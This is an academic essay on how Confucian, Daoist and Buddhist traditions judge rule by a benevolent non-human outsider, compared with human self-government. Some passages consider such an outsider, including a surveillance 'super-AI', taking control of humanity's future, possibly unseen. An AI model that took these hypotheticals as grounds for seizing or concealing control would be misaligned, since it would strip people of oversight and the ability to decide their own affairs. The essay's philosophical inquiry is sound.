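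Joseph Chan's position in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2013) lies between the two camps. Chan holds that service to the people justifies authority, so neither a king nor the people as a body has a natural right to it. But he thinks a good political relationship also needs mutual trust, in which rulers care for the people and the people willingly accept them. He supports elections both for their results and because they can express this acceptance. He would also add a second chamber, with members chosen by their colleagues for character and ability.

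Stephen Angle makes the Confucian argument that comes closest to treating self-government as intrinsically valuable. In *Contemporary Confucian Political Philosophy* (2012), he builds on the twentieth-century philosopher Mou Zongsan, who argued that even a sage must accept the limits of law. Angle adds that if everyone can and should grow in virtue, everyone needs a chance to take part in public life, because people who only receive good policies get no practice in public judgement or responsibility.

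In *Democracy after Virtue* (2018), Sungmoon Kim argues that people in modern East Asia hold many different views of the good life, so no group can simply claim the wisdom to rule the rest. He sees democracy as first of all a way for them to live together on equal terms. As they get used to it, they also come to value it as a way of life. His argument depends more on how East Asians with Confucian habits live now than on what Mencius meant.

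Jin tries to combine the two camps. He argues that Confucians may hold themselves to demanding ethical standards but must let ordinary people choose their rulers. The result is an elected government in which the elite do most of the governing.

Bell and Bai have the stronger case on who made political decisions in the ancient texts. Angle's premise that people need politics to become good is hard to find there. Mencius says that ruling the world is not one of a gentleman's joys (7A20) and that failure in public life takes nothing away from his nature (7A21). The democrats have a stronger case on what a Confucian should think now that elections are an option. All six philosophers earned their doctorates at British or American universities, so neither camp provides independent evidence of what Confucians would conclude without Western influence. But they know both traditions well and still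 disagree after reflection.

### Whether virtuous rule can last

Confucians have long known that a system built around good rulers will sometimes get a bad one. Tao describes how Mencius and Xunzi, the other great Confucian of his time, disagreed about what to do. Mencius accepted that a tyrant could be removed. Xunzi thought a bad heir would do damage only for a short time, whereas a change of dynasty could bring chaos and undo generations of moral progress. Tao thinks neither fully solved the problem.

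Huang Zongxi, a scholar who had resisted the Manchu conquest of China, argued in *Waiting for the Dawn* (1663) that in antiquity the people were the master and the ruler was the guest, who spent his life working for them. In his view, later rulers reversed the roles and treated the world as an estate to leave to their sons. Huang concluded that such rulers were the greatest harm in the world.

Huang Zongxi wanted the state to establish good laws before relying on good men. A strong prime minister would make up for weak emperors, because a state can choose its ministers for ability even when the throne passes from father to son. Schools would become centres of political criticism. Once a month the emperor would sit among the students at the imperial college while its head discussed the government's faults.

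Huang would have kept the emperor and given the power to criticise him mainly to scholars, so he was not a democrat. But he used Confucian ideas to argue for institutional limits on the throne about a century before Kant and Condorcet wrote. Chinese reformers arguing for constitutional government secretly circulated his book in the 1890s.

A recent objection is that even a government of able and virtuous people would be unstable. In *What's wrong with the idea of letting virtuous elites rule*, published in The Journal of Politics, Baldwin Wong points out that everyone can see why Lionel Messi belongs to football's elite, whereas people disagree about what governments should do and so about who is good at governing. He argues that under a meritocracy, those who disagree with the government have few ways to influence it, so they become estranged and stop paying attention to politics. When the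 government seriously harms their interests, they become angry and riot because they have no election to wait for, and afterwards they become apathetic again.

Meritocrats can reply that Bell's local elections and Bai's elected house would give people a peaceful way to complain. Neither, however, would let them replace the whole government. Meritocrats can also say that voters in democracies often feel estranged, which Wong accepts, though he thinks the problem is worse under meritocracy. How much worse depends on how many people disagree with their rulers, and surveys in several Asian countries have found high trust in unelected governments. Democrats reply that the top offices should be elected too, which would mean giving up the system Wong is criticising.

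Most of Wong's objection, like Sen's about famines, does not apply to the benevolent outsider case, because a competent outsider would not provoke riots by harming people's basic interests. People might still feel estranged from a civilisation heading somewhere they would not have chosen. If that feeling counts as a bad result, the terms of the case exclude it too. The remaining objection would then be that being unable to change course is bad even for people who do not mind, which Wong does not claim because his argument is about stability.

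### The human part in the order of the world

Other Confucian passages give humans a more active role. In *Analects* 15.29, Confucius says that humans can broaden the Way (*dao*), the right path for people and governments to follow, but that the Way does not broaden humans. Bradley (2014), in *Graham on Confucius IV*, takes the saying as a sign of Confucius's humanism. It implies that the right order depends on human effort, but not that everyone should have a say. In the preceding passage of the translation published online by UCLA, Confucius advises investigating for oneself whenever the multitude like or hate a man. The humans who broaden the Way may therefore be a small number of thoughtful people.

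Xunzi, writing in the third century BC, went further in his "Discourse on Heaven". He argued that the sun, moon and seasons were the same under the good king Yu as under the tyrant Jie, so Heaven cannot explain why Yu brought order and Jie disorder. In the translation published by Columbia University, he tells people in bad times not to resent Heaven, because their own Way is responsible. He says that Heaven has its seasons, Earth has its resources and humans have their government, and that humans form a triad with the other two by doing their part. He thought it foolish to neglect that part and place one's hopes in Heaven.

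In a passage from Knoblock's *Xunzi Excerpts*, Xunzi explains that people's unlimited desires led them to fight and become poor, until the ancient kings established ritual and moral rules so that there would be enough to go round. This resembles Kant's view that humans have to produce everything beyond their animal existence for themselves, except that in Xunzi's account the kings did the producing. Scholars disagree about how much the kings invented, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a continuing debate over whether Xunzi thought humans created the Way as a whole or discovered it. Machle, in *Nature and Heaven in the Xunzi*, disputes the common view that Xunzi just meant nature when he wrote about Heaven.

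Xunzi does not represent Confucians in general either, since scholars for most of imperial history cited him as a Confucian who had gone astray, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The *Doctrine of the Mean*, by contrast, was one of the four books that candidates for office had to master for centuries. Its chapter 22 describes a person of perfect sincerity, who fully develops his own nature and then helps other people and things develop theirs. Such a person can assist Heaven and Earth in transforming and nourishing the world, and so forms a triad with them. This triad depends on a person perfecting himself, whereas Xunzi's depends on human government.

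### A sage who is not human

Several Confucian reasons for accepting rule by a sage would apply equally to the benevolent outsider. If rulers have authority because they feed, protect and educate people, an outsider who does these things better has more authority. Mencius also argued from skill. He told the king of Qi that someone with a valuable piece of jade would leave the carving to a trained carver, and that a king should likewise let people who had studied government govern without interference. By this reasoning, a non-human who knew more about government would have an even stronger claim to do so.

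The Mandate of Heaven would not rule out a non-human ruler either, since its test is whether the people accept the ruler. But it would restrict how an outsider could come to power. Shun withdrew and waited for the people to come to him, and Mencius said that forcing out Yao's son would have made Shun a usurper. An outsider who took control without waiting for the people would fail to meet this standard, even if everyone was happy afterwards. Williams's aliens, who start running human affairs because they have concluded from experience that they must, would probably fail to meet it.

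Mencius also thought a good minister could take over from a bad ruler. Yi Yin banished the young king Taijia, taught him for three years, and gave him back his throne once he had reformed. Mencius thought this was right for someone with Yi Yin's integrity, but that it would be usurpation for anyone else. This example could justify an outsider taking charge of humanity during a dangerous period, though it gives less support to one who never hands power back.

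The sage's moral example is the reason for accepting benevolent rule that applies least well to a non-human ruler. In Confucian thought, a sage is a human being who has developed abilities that everyone has. *Rebuilding China's Political Philosophy* quotes Mencius's claim that anyone can become a Yao or a Shun, the legendary sage-kings, and Xunzi's view that ordinary people become sages by accumulating goodness through long effort. Mencius said that when Shun lived in the mountains, he hardly differed from the wild men around him. People who admire Shun can therefore see what they might make of themselves. A non-human ruler might be just as good, but its goodness would not show people what human beings can become.

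One could reply that such a ruler could teach through human examples. Mencius thought the sages of the past could inspire people a hundred generations later, so an outsider might run excellent schools where children learned about Shun. *The Rule of Virtue* (Lan, Zhu and Liu 2021) argues that Confucians should judge policies partly by whether they make society morally better, and those schools might meet that standard. But the children would also learn that they would never govern the world as the best human beings once had.

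A related difficulty is that Confucians expect people to learn virtue in families and other close relationships. Yao tested Shun by giving him public duties, but Mencius admired Shun above all as a son who still longed for his parents' love after they had tried to kill him. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, discusses a version of this problem for AI. Confucius said that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a fixed use, and critics such as Sor-Hoon Tan argue that AI lacks real human relationships. Seok replies that a machine could learn the duties of particular roles by interacting with people over time. However, he has companions and advisers in mind, and it is much easier to imagine a machine as a good companion than as father and mother to the people, which is what Mencius wanted a king to be.

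The parental image doesn't clearly exclude non-humans, since no king was literally his subjects' father. The attitude it calls for matters more. In 7A37, Mencius says that feeding someone without love is treating them like a pig, and that loving them without respect is treating them like a domestic animal. He was complaining about how rulers treated gentlemen like himself, but a modern Confucian could extend the complaint to everyone. A non-human ruler that kept humans comfortable only because it was fond of them would then fall short. One that also respected them would meet that standard, unless respect requires letting them govern themselves, as Angle's argument suggests but Mencius's does not.

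Tao imagines a "super-AI" that takes the sage ruler's place and uses mass surveillance to remove people's individual differences and produce perfect harmony. He doubts whether that would be a utopia. But his example combines non-human rule with tyranny, and a Confucian could also object to such tyranny by a human emperor.

The triad gives a Confucian a reason to object even to a kind and respectful outsider, because that ruler would take over the part that belongs to humans. Xunzi's version is weaker than it looks, since he wanted people to rely on their own government because Heaven would not help them, and the outsider does help. The *Doctrine of the Mean* gives a better reason, since it values the human contribution even though Heaven and Earth already nourish the world. But a single sage can make that contribution for everyone, so a Confucian who refused the outsider on these grounds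 could still accept a human emperor. That Confucian would be defending humanity's place in the world more than most people's right to decide what happens in it.

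## Daoist wu wei and the ruler who does not interfere

Confucians wanted a king whom the people loved. Chapter 17 of the *Daodejing*, the founding classic of Daoism, ranks that king second, below a ruler whose subjects barely know he exists.

Laozi, the "Old Master", is traditionally considered the author of the Daodejing and an older contemporary of Confucius. Eno (2010), in *Daodejing*, treats him as a legend and thinks that several very different authors and editors compiled the text over perhaps a century. It has eighty-one short chapters, many of them collections of sayings, and Eno doubts that they were based on a consistent philosophy.

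Wu wei, literally "non-action", means acting or ruling without forcing or interfering. Ziran, literally "so of itself", describes what happens spontaneously, without outside direction. Chapter 57 of the *Laozi* connects the two. A sage says that he does nothing and the people transform themselves, and that he engages in no activity and they prosper on their own. The chapter's reasons for restraint are that the people grow poorer as prohibitions increase and that clearer laws bring more thieves. A ruler can still act under wu wei. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Laozi* contrasts it with action driven by self-serving desire, which leads rulers into wars, cruel punishments and heavy taxes.

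### Why nobody should steer the world

Chapter 29 applies the warning to the whole world. In Ivanhoe's translation of the *Laozi*, those who would gain the world "and do something with it" will fail. The world is a "spiritual vessel", and people who try to use it ruin it. The chapter adds that things sometimes lead and sometimes follow, and are sometimes strong and sometimes weak. This seems to explain the failure, since anyone who steers has to pick a direction and hold to it while things keep changing into their opposites.

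The argument in chapter 29 of Laozi's *Tao Te Ching* applies to a conqueror and a Confucian sage alike, and it would apply equally to an assembly of the whole human race. Condorcet hoped that people would free themselves from the rule of chance, but by this reasoning they would wreck whatever they took hold of. James Legge's Victorian translation narrows the target to someone who wants the kingdom "for himself", though the Chinese has no equivalent of those words.

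However, the benevolent outsider case assumes that the steering succeeds, and someone who believes chapter 29 will reject that assumption. To object even to successful steering, they would have to think that what happens of itself is better than what somebody arranges, even if the arranged world is just as peaceful and healthy. Chapter 51 comes close to this view when it praises the Way, the source and pattern of all things, for producing creatures without possessing them and leading them without lording it over them.

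Chapter 80 describes how people would live if nobody directed society. The state is small and has few inhabitants. They have boats, carts and weapons but no use for them, and they keep records with knotted cords instead of writing. They enjoy their food and their homes. They can hear the roosters and dogs of the next state, yet they grow old and die without ever visiting it. Humanity makes no collective decisions, because people from different states never meet. Neither humans nor anyone else controls the future, and the chapter presents this as a happy situation.

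But the chapter is also a set of instructions. Ivanhoe's translation repeats the phrase "make sure that", as in making sure that the people never use their labour-saving tools. Apparently someone other than the people has decided that they will live simply.

### What the people say in chapter 17

The same difficulty affects the book's best-known account of good government. Chapter 17 ranks four kinds of ruler from best to worst: the one people barely notice, the one they love and praise, the one they fear and the one they revile. When the best ruler's work is complete, the people all say, in Ivanhoe's version, "This is just how we are." Literally, they say that they are this way ziran, and many English versions have them say that they did it themselves.

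Several chapters of the Daodejing suggest that people manage well when rulers leave them alone, which would make restraint the ruler's achievement. In chapter 32, people are peaceful and just without any decree. In chapter 64, sages support creatures in their natural condition and never dare to act.

Or the people may be mistaken, because the ruler managed them too skilfully for them to notice. Chapter 3 says that sages keep the people without knowledge or desires. In chapter 65, the ancient masters of the Way kept the people in the dark, because people who know too much are hard to govern. Chapter 66 advises anyone who wants to be above the people to proclaim that he is below them. In chapter 37, creatures transform themselves, but if any still want to act, the speaker will "press them down".

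These readings imply opposite judgments of the benevolent outsider. If the people in chapter 17 are right, an outsider who steers humanity's future is a worse ruler than one who leaves it alone, however good the results. If they are mistaken, the outsider could be the best ruler, provided it stays hidden. It might even be better than a human emperor, whose palaces and tax collectors make his rule visible. Williams's aliens rule openly, so they would rank second at best.

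The wording of chapter 38 may help to decide between them. *From Noncoercive Action to Shapelessness*, an article on Laozi's political philosophy, translates it as a ranking of rulers. The ruler of the highest virtue does not coerce people, and they do not think that he does. The ruler of the highest benevolence does coerce them, but they do not feel it. The people might be unable to tell these two rulers apart, yet the chapter ranks the second lower. If this translation is correct, whoever wrote the chapter had considered the hidden manager and judged him inferior. But Ivanhoe takes the same words to be about motives, so that people of the highest benevolence act "without ulterior motives". On his reading, the chapter has no bearing on the question.

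In 1993 archaeologists excavated a tomb of about 300 BC at Guodian, in central China, and found the oldest manuscripts of the *Daodejing*, bamboo slips with about 2,000 characters that match the text. The slips include chapters 17, 32 and 57, but not 3, 36 or 65, which contain some of the most manipulative advice. An editor more interested in statecraft might have added those later. The evidence is suggestive at most, because robbers had entered the tomb before the archaeologists, and the slips also lack chapters 29 and 80 but include chapter 66.

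The first reading therefore seems the better account of chapter 17, though not of the whole book as later generations knew it. Even on that reading, the people have gone on living as they do because nobody has stopped them, and they do not claim to have chosen their way of life. Kant wanted more than this, and the villagers of chapter 80 resemble his Arcadian shepherds.

### Non-action as a technique of rule

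Rulers had good reason to like the *Daodejing* because, as Eno points out, it seemed to offer them power if they gave up any interest in having it.

The oldest surviving commentary on the *Daodejing* consists of two chapters of the *Han Feizi*, the book attributed to Han Fei (died 233 BC), who wanted rulers to depend on law and punishment instead of virtue. Scholars disagree about whether he wrote these chapters himself. Chapter 36 of the *Daodejing* warns against showing people the "sharp implements of the state", which the commentary identifies as rewards and punishments. A ruler controls his ministers by keeping these in his own hands, but if his ministers get hold of them, they control him. Chapter 60 compares ruling a great state to cooking a small fish. The commentary explains that constantly changing the laws makes the people suffer, just as constantly turning the fish spoils it, so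 non-interference here means leaving the laws alone once they are in place.

Huang-Lao thought, named after the legendary Yellow Emperor (Huangdi) and Laozi, combined non-action with law in a similar way. It was influential at the early Han court in the second century BC. A silk manuscript from a tomb of 168 BC at Mawangdui has four texts before the *Daodejing*, and many scholars assign these four to the Huang-Lao school. The first opens with the claim that the Way produces law.

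The chancellor Cao Shen, who took office in 193 BC, put this idea into practice. A Huang-Lao teacher had told him that if those in charge valued stillness, the people would settle themselves. According to the historian Sima Qian, Cao drank all day, and when officials came to him with proposals he gave them wine until they forgot what they had come to say. When the young emperor complained, Cao replied that the dynasty's founder and the previous chancellor had already made the laws clear, so he and the emperor needed only to preserve them.

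Cao's restraint was a relief after the forced labour and harsh punishments of the previous dynasty, and Sima Qian reports that everyone praised him. People had more freedom in their daily lives, but no more say over the laws or who ruled. A follower of Huang-Lao would have little reason to object if an outsider governed humanity in the same way, fixing the direction of civilisation once and then leaving everyone in peace.

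### The horse-trainer

The other great Daoist classic, the *Zhuangzi*, includes a chapter called "Horses' Hooves" that is much more hostile to government. Most scholars think a later author wrote the chapter, not Zhuang Zhou, the fourth-century BCE philosopher the book is named after.

The "Horses' Hooves" chapter of the *Zhuangzi* compares governing people to training horses. Wild horses have hooves that can tread frost and snow and coats that keep out the wind, and they eat grass, drink from streams and kick up their heels. Bo Le, the most famous judge of horses in Chinese tradition, announces that he is good at handling them. By the time he has branded, clipped, haltered and stabled them, two or three in every ten are dead. After he has starved them, raced them and drilled them with bit and whip, more than half are dead. People have praised Bo Le for generations, but according to the chapter,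 the men who handle the affairs of the world commit "the same fault" as he does, in the translation on Terebess Asia Online.

The author's alternative is to leave people with the nature they already have. They weave their own clothes, grow their own food and do not divide into factions. In the age of perfect virtue they lived among the birds and animals, and nobody knew the difference between a gentleman and a commoner. In the author's account, the sages ruined this by inventing benevolence, righteousness and ritual. In the Chinese text of *Horses's Hoofs* on the Chinese Text Project, the author asks how anyone could make ceremonial tablets without breaking up white jade. Mencius had used jade carving to argue the opposite case, for government by experts.

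Defenders of the benevolent outsider can reply that Bo Le is a poor comparison. He trains horses for human purposes and kills most of them, whereas the outsider wants what is good for people and is competent to provide it. Another story in the *Zhuangzi* is a closer comparison. A seabird lands outside the capital of Lu, and the delighted marquis treats it as he would like to be treated himself, with wine in the ancestral temple, the finest music and the meat of a great sacrifice. The bird is dazed and miserable, eats nothing, and dies after three days.

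The marquis, who belongs to a different species from the bird, is kind but ignorant of what it needs. The story goes on to recommend letting the bird nest in the forest and feed on fish, as a competent host would have done. The story is therefore compatible with a non-human ruler that understood people perfectly, provided it understood that it should leave them alone. Pettit's horse is unfree under even the most relaxed rider, whereas the *Zhuangzi* criticizes what handlers actually do to horses, so a keeper who only guarded the pasture might escape its criticism.

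Bao Jingyan, who lived around AD 300, turned these ideas into an argument against having rulers at all. In *Neither Lord Nor Subject*, he attacks the Confucian claim that Heaven created the people and then set rulers over them. He replies that rule began when the strong oppressed the weak and the clever tricked the simple, without any part played by Heaven. He objects to good kings too. When the founder of the Zhou dynasty overthrew the last Shang king, he won the people's gratitude by giving out the treasure and grain that the Shang king had hoarded. Bao thinks they would have been happier still if nobody had taken it from them.

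This is a better argument against benevolent rule than the story of the horse-trainer, because it starts from the premise that the ruler does good. But it shows only that kings relieve suffering that other kings caused. An outsider who cured diseases would be giving people something no ruler had taken away.

Ge Hong, the scholar who preserved Bao's treatise by quoting it in a rebuttal, saw this weakness. He asked whether Bao would really want to live in a nest or a cave, swim across rivers and give up medicine when he was ill. *No Easy Way Out*, from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, explains that Ge Hong thought the imperfect present was still better than the primitive past. He did not simply defend Confucian tradition, since he also practised alchemy in the hope of becoming immortal.

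### Refusing to steer and refusing to be steered

Together, "Horses' Hooves" and Bao's treatise support the position that a person can reject the idea that humanity should plan its own future and still object to anyone else planning it. Such a person would oppose both the outsider and Condorcet, for reasons that have little to do with the species loyalty Williams described. Ivanhoe notes that in the *Daodejing* humans have a place in the Way but not a particularly exalted one. The objection is to anyone forcing things, and it applies equally to a human emperor.

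The *Daodejing* supports this position less firmly if it is a book of advice for kings. Roger Ames argued in *Is Political Taoism Anarchism?* (1983) that Daoist political thought is essentially anarchist. He held that it rejects coercive authority and that its ideal ruler merely coordinates what people do naturally. But to show that Daoists had a practical programme for reaching such a society, Ames drew on the *Huainanzi*, a later Han compilation. Alex Feldt replied in 2010 that the *Daodejing* always assumes a single legitimate ruler. He thought that a ruler must be able to force people to act, and that the Daoist king stays passive only because his ministers act for him.

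Flavel and Hall (2020), in *State Maternalism*, reject both accounts. They object that no chapter of the *Daodejing* describes ministers coercing people on the king's behalf. Feldt considers a ruler without coercive power impossible, but they argue that this is the paradox the *Daodejing* celebrates. They agree with Feldt that the sage holds a central position of authority, and call him a "maternal overseer" who rears the people without possessing or commanding them.

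Feldt's reading of the *Daodejing* allows an outsider to govern through deputies. Flavel and Hall's reading rules out only an outsider that coerces, so a gentle one could watch over humanity indefinitely. Chapter 49 supports their reading, since its sages take the people's hearts as their own but also regard the people as children. On both readings, a wise ruler grants non-interference, and the people have no right to demand it.

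Traditional commentators disagreed about whether sages are a different kind of being from everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the commentary attributed to Heshang Gong says that sages have a rare and perfect endowment of *qi*, the vital energy that makes up all things, and are therefore born to guide people whose desires would otherwise run wild. A superior non-human would fit this role well. Wang Bi, writing in the third century AD, thought that sages have the same nature as everyone else but have fully realised it. On this view, ordinary people already have what they need to live well, so it is harder to see why they would need a superior being to direct them.

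Daoists probably agreed with kings less than the surviving record suggests. At least eight emperors wrote or commissioned commentaries on the *Daodejing*, whereas Bao's attack on rulers survives only in Ge Hong's refutation of it. Other Daoists may have shared Bao's view but found no one willing to copy their work.

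## Buddhist non-self and the value of governing ourselves

According to the Buddhist doctrine of non-self, no lasting, controlling self exists behind a person's changing states. In the early discourses, however, the Buddha rejects the idea that nobody acts. This counts against an argument someone could base on the doctrine, that people without selves do not author anything and so lose nothing when another being decides for them. A Buddhist who accepted that argument could welcome the benevolent outsider, whereas Daoists objected to anyone forcing the course of events.

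### What nobody can command

The best-known argument for non-self comes from the Anattalakkhana Sutta, a discourse of the Buddha, who taught in northern India around the fifth century BC. In the translation *The Five (Brethren)*, he speaks to five monks about the five things that make up a person: form (the body), feeling, perception, fabrications (intentions and other mental constructions) and consciousness. He argues that if the body were the self, it would not fall ill, and people could decide what it is like by saying "Let my form be thus." They can't, so the body is not self. He repeats the argument for the other four. He then gets the monks to agree that all five are inconstant, that whatever is inconstant is stressful, and that it makes no sense to regard such a thing as "my self".

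The argument from command sets a very high standard, since only a complete master of body and mind would count as a self. People can't order an illness to go away, but they can see a doctor. The case for self-determination requires only this kind of partial control. Even Kant didn't think humans fully directed their history.

Buddhists also disagree about how much the discourse denies. The American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu argues that the Buddha was teaching people to stop identifying with body and mind, and that he declined to say whether a self exists. On this reading, non-self is advice rather than a claim about what exists, which makes it even harder to draw conclusions from it about who should govern.

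### Acting without a controlling self

In another discourse, the Attakari Sutta, a brahmin tells the Buddha that there is no "self-doer" and no "other-doer". In the translation on Access to Insight, the Buddha replies that he has never seen or heard of such a doctrine, and asks how a man who moves forward and back by himself could hold it. The brahmin admits that people can initiate actions and that we can see them do so. The Buddha concludes that we can tell the person who acts (the "self-doer") from someone else who acts (the "other-doer"). He makes the same point about exertion, effort, steadfastness, persistence and endeavour. According to a note in Dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the Buddha is pointing out the obvious fact that the brahmin has come of his own free will.

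The Buddha doesn't explain how anyone can initiate an action without a controlling self, but he insists that doing something oneself is different from having someone else do it. The argument for welcoming the outsider works only if there is no such difference.

Buddhist ethics depends on that difference. In a passage translated in *What is Kamma?*, the Buddha identifies kamma, or morally significant action, with intention. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Titthāyatanasuttaṁ (Aṅg. 3.62)*, he criticises the view that everything people experience results from past deeds, because it leads to inaction. The *Dhammapada*, a collection of the Buddha's verses, adds that nobody can purify another person and that Buddhas only show the way. An outsider could feed, heal and teach everyone, but it could not become enlightened for them. However, people could practise under any ruler who left them time for it,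 so the need to reach enlightenment oneself is not a reason to want humanity to govern itself.

Later Buddhists reconciled non-self with ordinary talk about people by distinguishing conventional from ultimate truth. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nagasena asks a Greek king whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the pole. The king admits that "chariot" is only a name people use when the parts are together, and Nagasena says the same about his own name. The philosopher Vasubandhu, writing around the fifth century AD, proposed a test. If we lose the idea of a thing once we break it up, physically or in thought, the thing is only conventionally real. By this test, pots and people are only conventionally real. Statements about such things can still be conventionally true, for example that the king came by chariot.

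The argument for welcoming the outsider mixes the two levels. At the ultimate level there are no human authors, but there is no outsider either, since it too would be a collection of changing states. At the conventional level, the outsider decides things that people used to decide, and those people can reasonably ask whether they have lost something.

A better version of the argument stays at the ultimate level. The eighth-century monk Shantideva wrote that a person is unreal in the same way as a queue or an army. He concluded that suffering has no owner and that we should prevent it simply because it is suffering. If only suffering matters, it makes no difference who prevents it, and a competent outsider should take over. The scholar Paul Williams objected in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that pain cannot exist without someone who is in pain, so Shantideva's argument would leave no one to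 feel compassion for. Shantideva also wanted his readers to take on the suffering of others as their own task, not leave it to someone else. But a reader who cared only about getting the task done might well hand it to a more capable outsider, and a Buddhist would need a further reason why they should not.

### Whether humanity is less real than a person

Vasubandhu's test gives no reason to consider humanity less real than a person, even if a person is only a convenient name for many parts and humanity is made up of persons. Pots, persons and armies all fail the test equally.

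One early discourse, the Culasaccaka Sutta, even suggests that groups can have more control than individuals. In it, a debater named Saccaka claims that his body is his self. The Buddha asks whether a king has the power to execute, fine or banish people in his own realm. Saccaka says yes, and adds that even the Vajjians and the Mallas, peoples governed by assemblies, have this power. The Buddha then asks whether Saccaka has such power over his own body, and Saccaka has no answer. On this argument, a self would need to command the body as a state commands its subjects.

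The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view of persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and thought the Buddha would have agreed with him. According to his reductionism, a person's existence consists only in a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. The two people who woke up would both have his memories and intentions. They could not both be him, but he thought this outcome would be about as good as ordinary survival. He concluded that what matters is psychological connection, which comes in degrees, and that identity does not matter in itself.

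Parfit compared persons to nations. Most people accept that a nation is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory, but they don't conclude that self-government doesn't matter. The Asian and African delegates who condemned colonial rule at the United Nations in 1960 did not need to believe that a nation exists separately from its citizens and territory.

Two of Parfit's critics help explain why. Mark Johnston argued in 1997 that people's ordinary concern for themselves and their friends never rested on a theory about deep selves, so they need not give it up when philosophers refute that theory. The same could be true of concern about who governs. Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in 1989 that people must think of themselves as unified in order to act, because each person has one body and must settle on one thing to do with it, whatever the metaphysics.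 She made the same point about states, arguing that citizens become a single agent only when they adopt ways of settling conflicts and making decisions together.

Humanity fares worse than a person by Korsgaard's standard, though for practical reasons. A person's plans lead directly to their later actions, whereas humanity has no common memory apart from its records and few procedures for deciding anything as a whole. The outsider might therefore be taking away a capacity that humanity has barely developed. Losing the chance to develop it could still be a serious loss, but the claim that humanity now decides its own future is partly a hope.

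### Kings, gods and assemblies

Buddhist political thought offers more direct evidence about who should rule. The Aggañña Sutta, an early discourse, tells how the first king took office. In Pure Dhamma's *DN 27 What Came First*, radiant beings gradually become solid through greed, start hoarding rice and divide up the fields. When one of them keeps stealing, they decide to elect someone to accuse, blame and banish wrongdoers in return for a share of the rice. They ask the best-looking among them, who agrees and is called Mahasammata, which the text explains as "elected by the people".

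The Buddha tells this story to refute brahmins who claim to have been born from the mouth of the god Brahma. He says that the ruling class came from the same beings as everyone else, from "those like them, not unlike". A ruler therefore had authority because people asked him to do a job. People could in principle offer the job to a non-human, but nothing in the story entitles a superior species to take it.

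But the agreement seems hard to undo. Moore, in *Post-Canonical Buddhist Political Thought*, compares it to a primitive social contract, but finds no right to resist a bad king and no way to renegotiate its terms. On his reading, the early discourses generally favour monarchy by an enlightened king. Their ideal is the wheel-turning king, whose spiritual progress allows him to conquer his neighbours without violence. His power depends on his own virtue, so his heir can't simply inherit it. One such king, Mahasudassana, gives poor people food, clothing and somewhere to sleep. In another discourse, a king abandons his predecessors' practices for his own ideas and fails to provide for the poor. Theft follows, then punishment and killing, and society declines for many generations.

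This ideal resembles the Confucian sage-king, but Buddhists had less trouble imagining non-humans taking part in government. Moore describes the *Golden Light Sutra*, an influential text from before the fifth century AD, in which the Buddha and celestial beings protect kings who rule rightly and punish those who don't. Other texts treat living kings as bodhisattvas, beings on the way to becoming Buddhas. People who accepted these texts already believed that wiser, more powerful beings watched over human politics, but they expected those beings to supervise human kings rather than replace them.

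The early discourses also praise government by assembly. When King Ajatasattu planned to attack the Vajjians, the Buddha said that they would prosper as long as they kept meeting often and in harmony and kept to their traditional institutions. He then gave his monks similar advice. Some scholars infer that he preferred republics and accepted kings only because his order needed their protection. Moore disagrees, since the Buddha endorsed monarchy for lay society everywhere else in the early texts. The Vajjians were also facing an invasion, so the advice may concern defence more than self-rule.

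The order of monks is the better example. According to the account of the Buddha's last months, he told his attendant Ananda that he did not think of himself as the one who should lead the order, and he named no successor. In *Moggallāna the Guardsman*, a discourse set soon after his death, the monks have no appointed leader and rely on his teaching, the Dhamma. They made decisions through formal motions in meetings. Though they denied that they had selves, they still worked out in detail how to govern themselves. The monks considered the Buddha the wisest being available, and he left them to run the order without him. But he was dying and had already given them their rules, so his example doesn't show that he would have wanted an immortal teacher to step aside.

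Moore says that for nearly two thousand years, Buddhist writers considered only monarchy suitable for lay people. Between about 1850 and 1950, almost every country with a Buddhist majority gave up absolute monarchy, with Bhutan among the last. Colonialism and modernisation drove much of this change. According to Buddhistdoor Global's review of his later book, Moore found no single reason for it, since some countries acted on principle, some responded pragmatically to colonial pressure, and in others the cause is unclear. Most Buddhists today think their religion at least permits republican government. They still believe in non-self, so the doctrine evidently does not commit them to either form of government.

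### A righteous dictator or a democratic Buddha

Two twentieth-century Buddhists drew opposite political conclusions from these sources. The Thai monk Buddhadasa (1906–1993), his country's leading Buddhist reformer, at first discussed politics mainly in terms of democracy, as Suan Mokkh's *Buddhadasa Bhikkhu and His Practice of Dhammic Socialism* explains. He began to speak of "dhammic socialism" when fighting between communist insurgents and the American-backed military was killing tens of thousands of people and monks who commented on politics faced threats. *Buddhadasa Bhikkhu and the Theory of Dhammic Socialism* (2003) traces his political theory to the idea that social and political structures should follow Buddhist doctrine.

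In "A Dictatorial Dhammic Socialism", an essay in *Dhammic Socialism*, Buddhadasa (1986) argued that liberal democracy leaves people free to follow their greed, hatred and delusion, and that a ruler with the ten traditional royal virtues could act quickly for everyone's good. By "dictatorial" he meant firm and fast, which he distinguished from tyranny. His model was the emperor Ashoka.

Buddhadasa's argument supports the outsider better than the argument from non-self does, because he could accept that people make decisions and still think that selfish decisions are not worth protecting. But many collective decisions, such as which sciences to pursue or what to build, have little to do with greed, and he gives no reason why a ruler should make those too. Some readers also doubt that he abandoned democracy. Yoodee, Prommak and Krutchon (2025), in *Democracy in the Dhammic Socialism Principles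 of Buddhadasa Bhikkhu*, interpret him as wanting a democracy based on the Dhamma that balances individual freedom with fairness to society.

B. R. Ambedkar (1891–1956) came from a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable and chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. In 1949 he told the Constituent Assembly that India had known parliamentary procedure long before the British came. He cited the Buddhist order's rules for motions, quorums and counting votes, which he thought the order had borrowed from the political assemblies of its time. In 1956 he converted to Buddhism with several hundred thousand followers.

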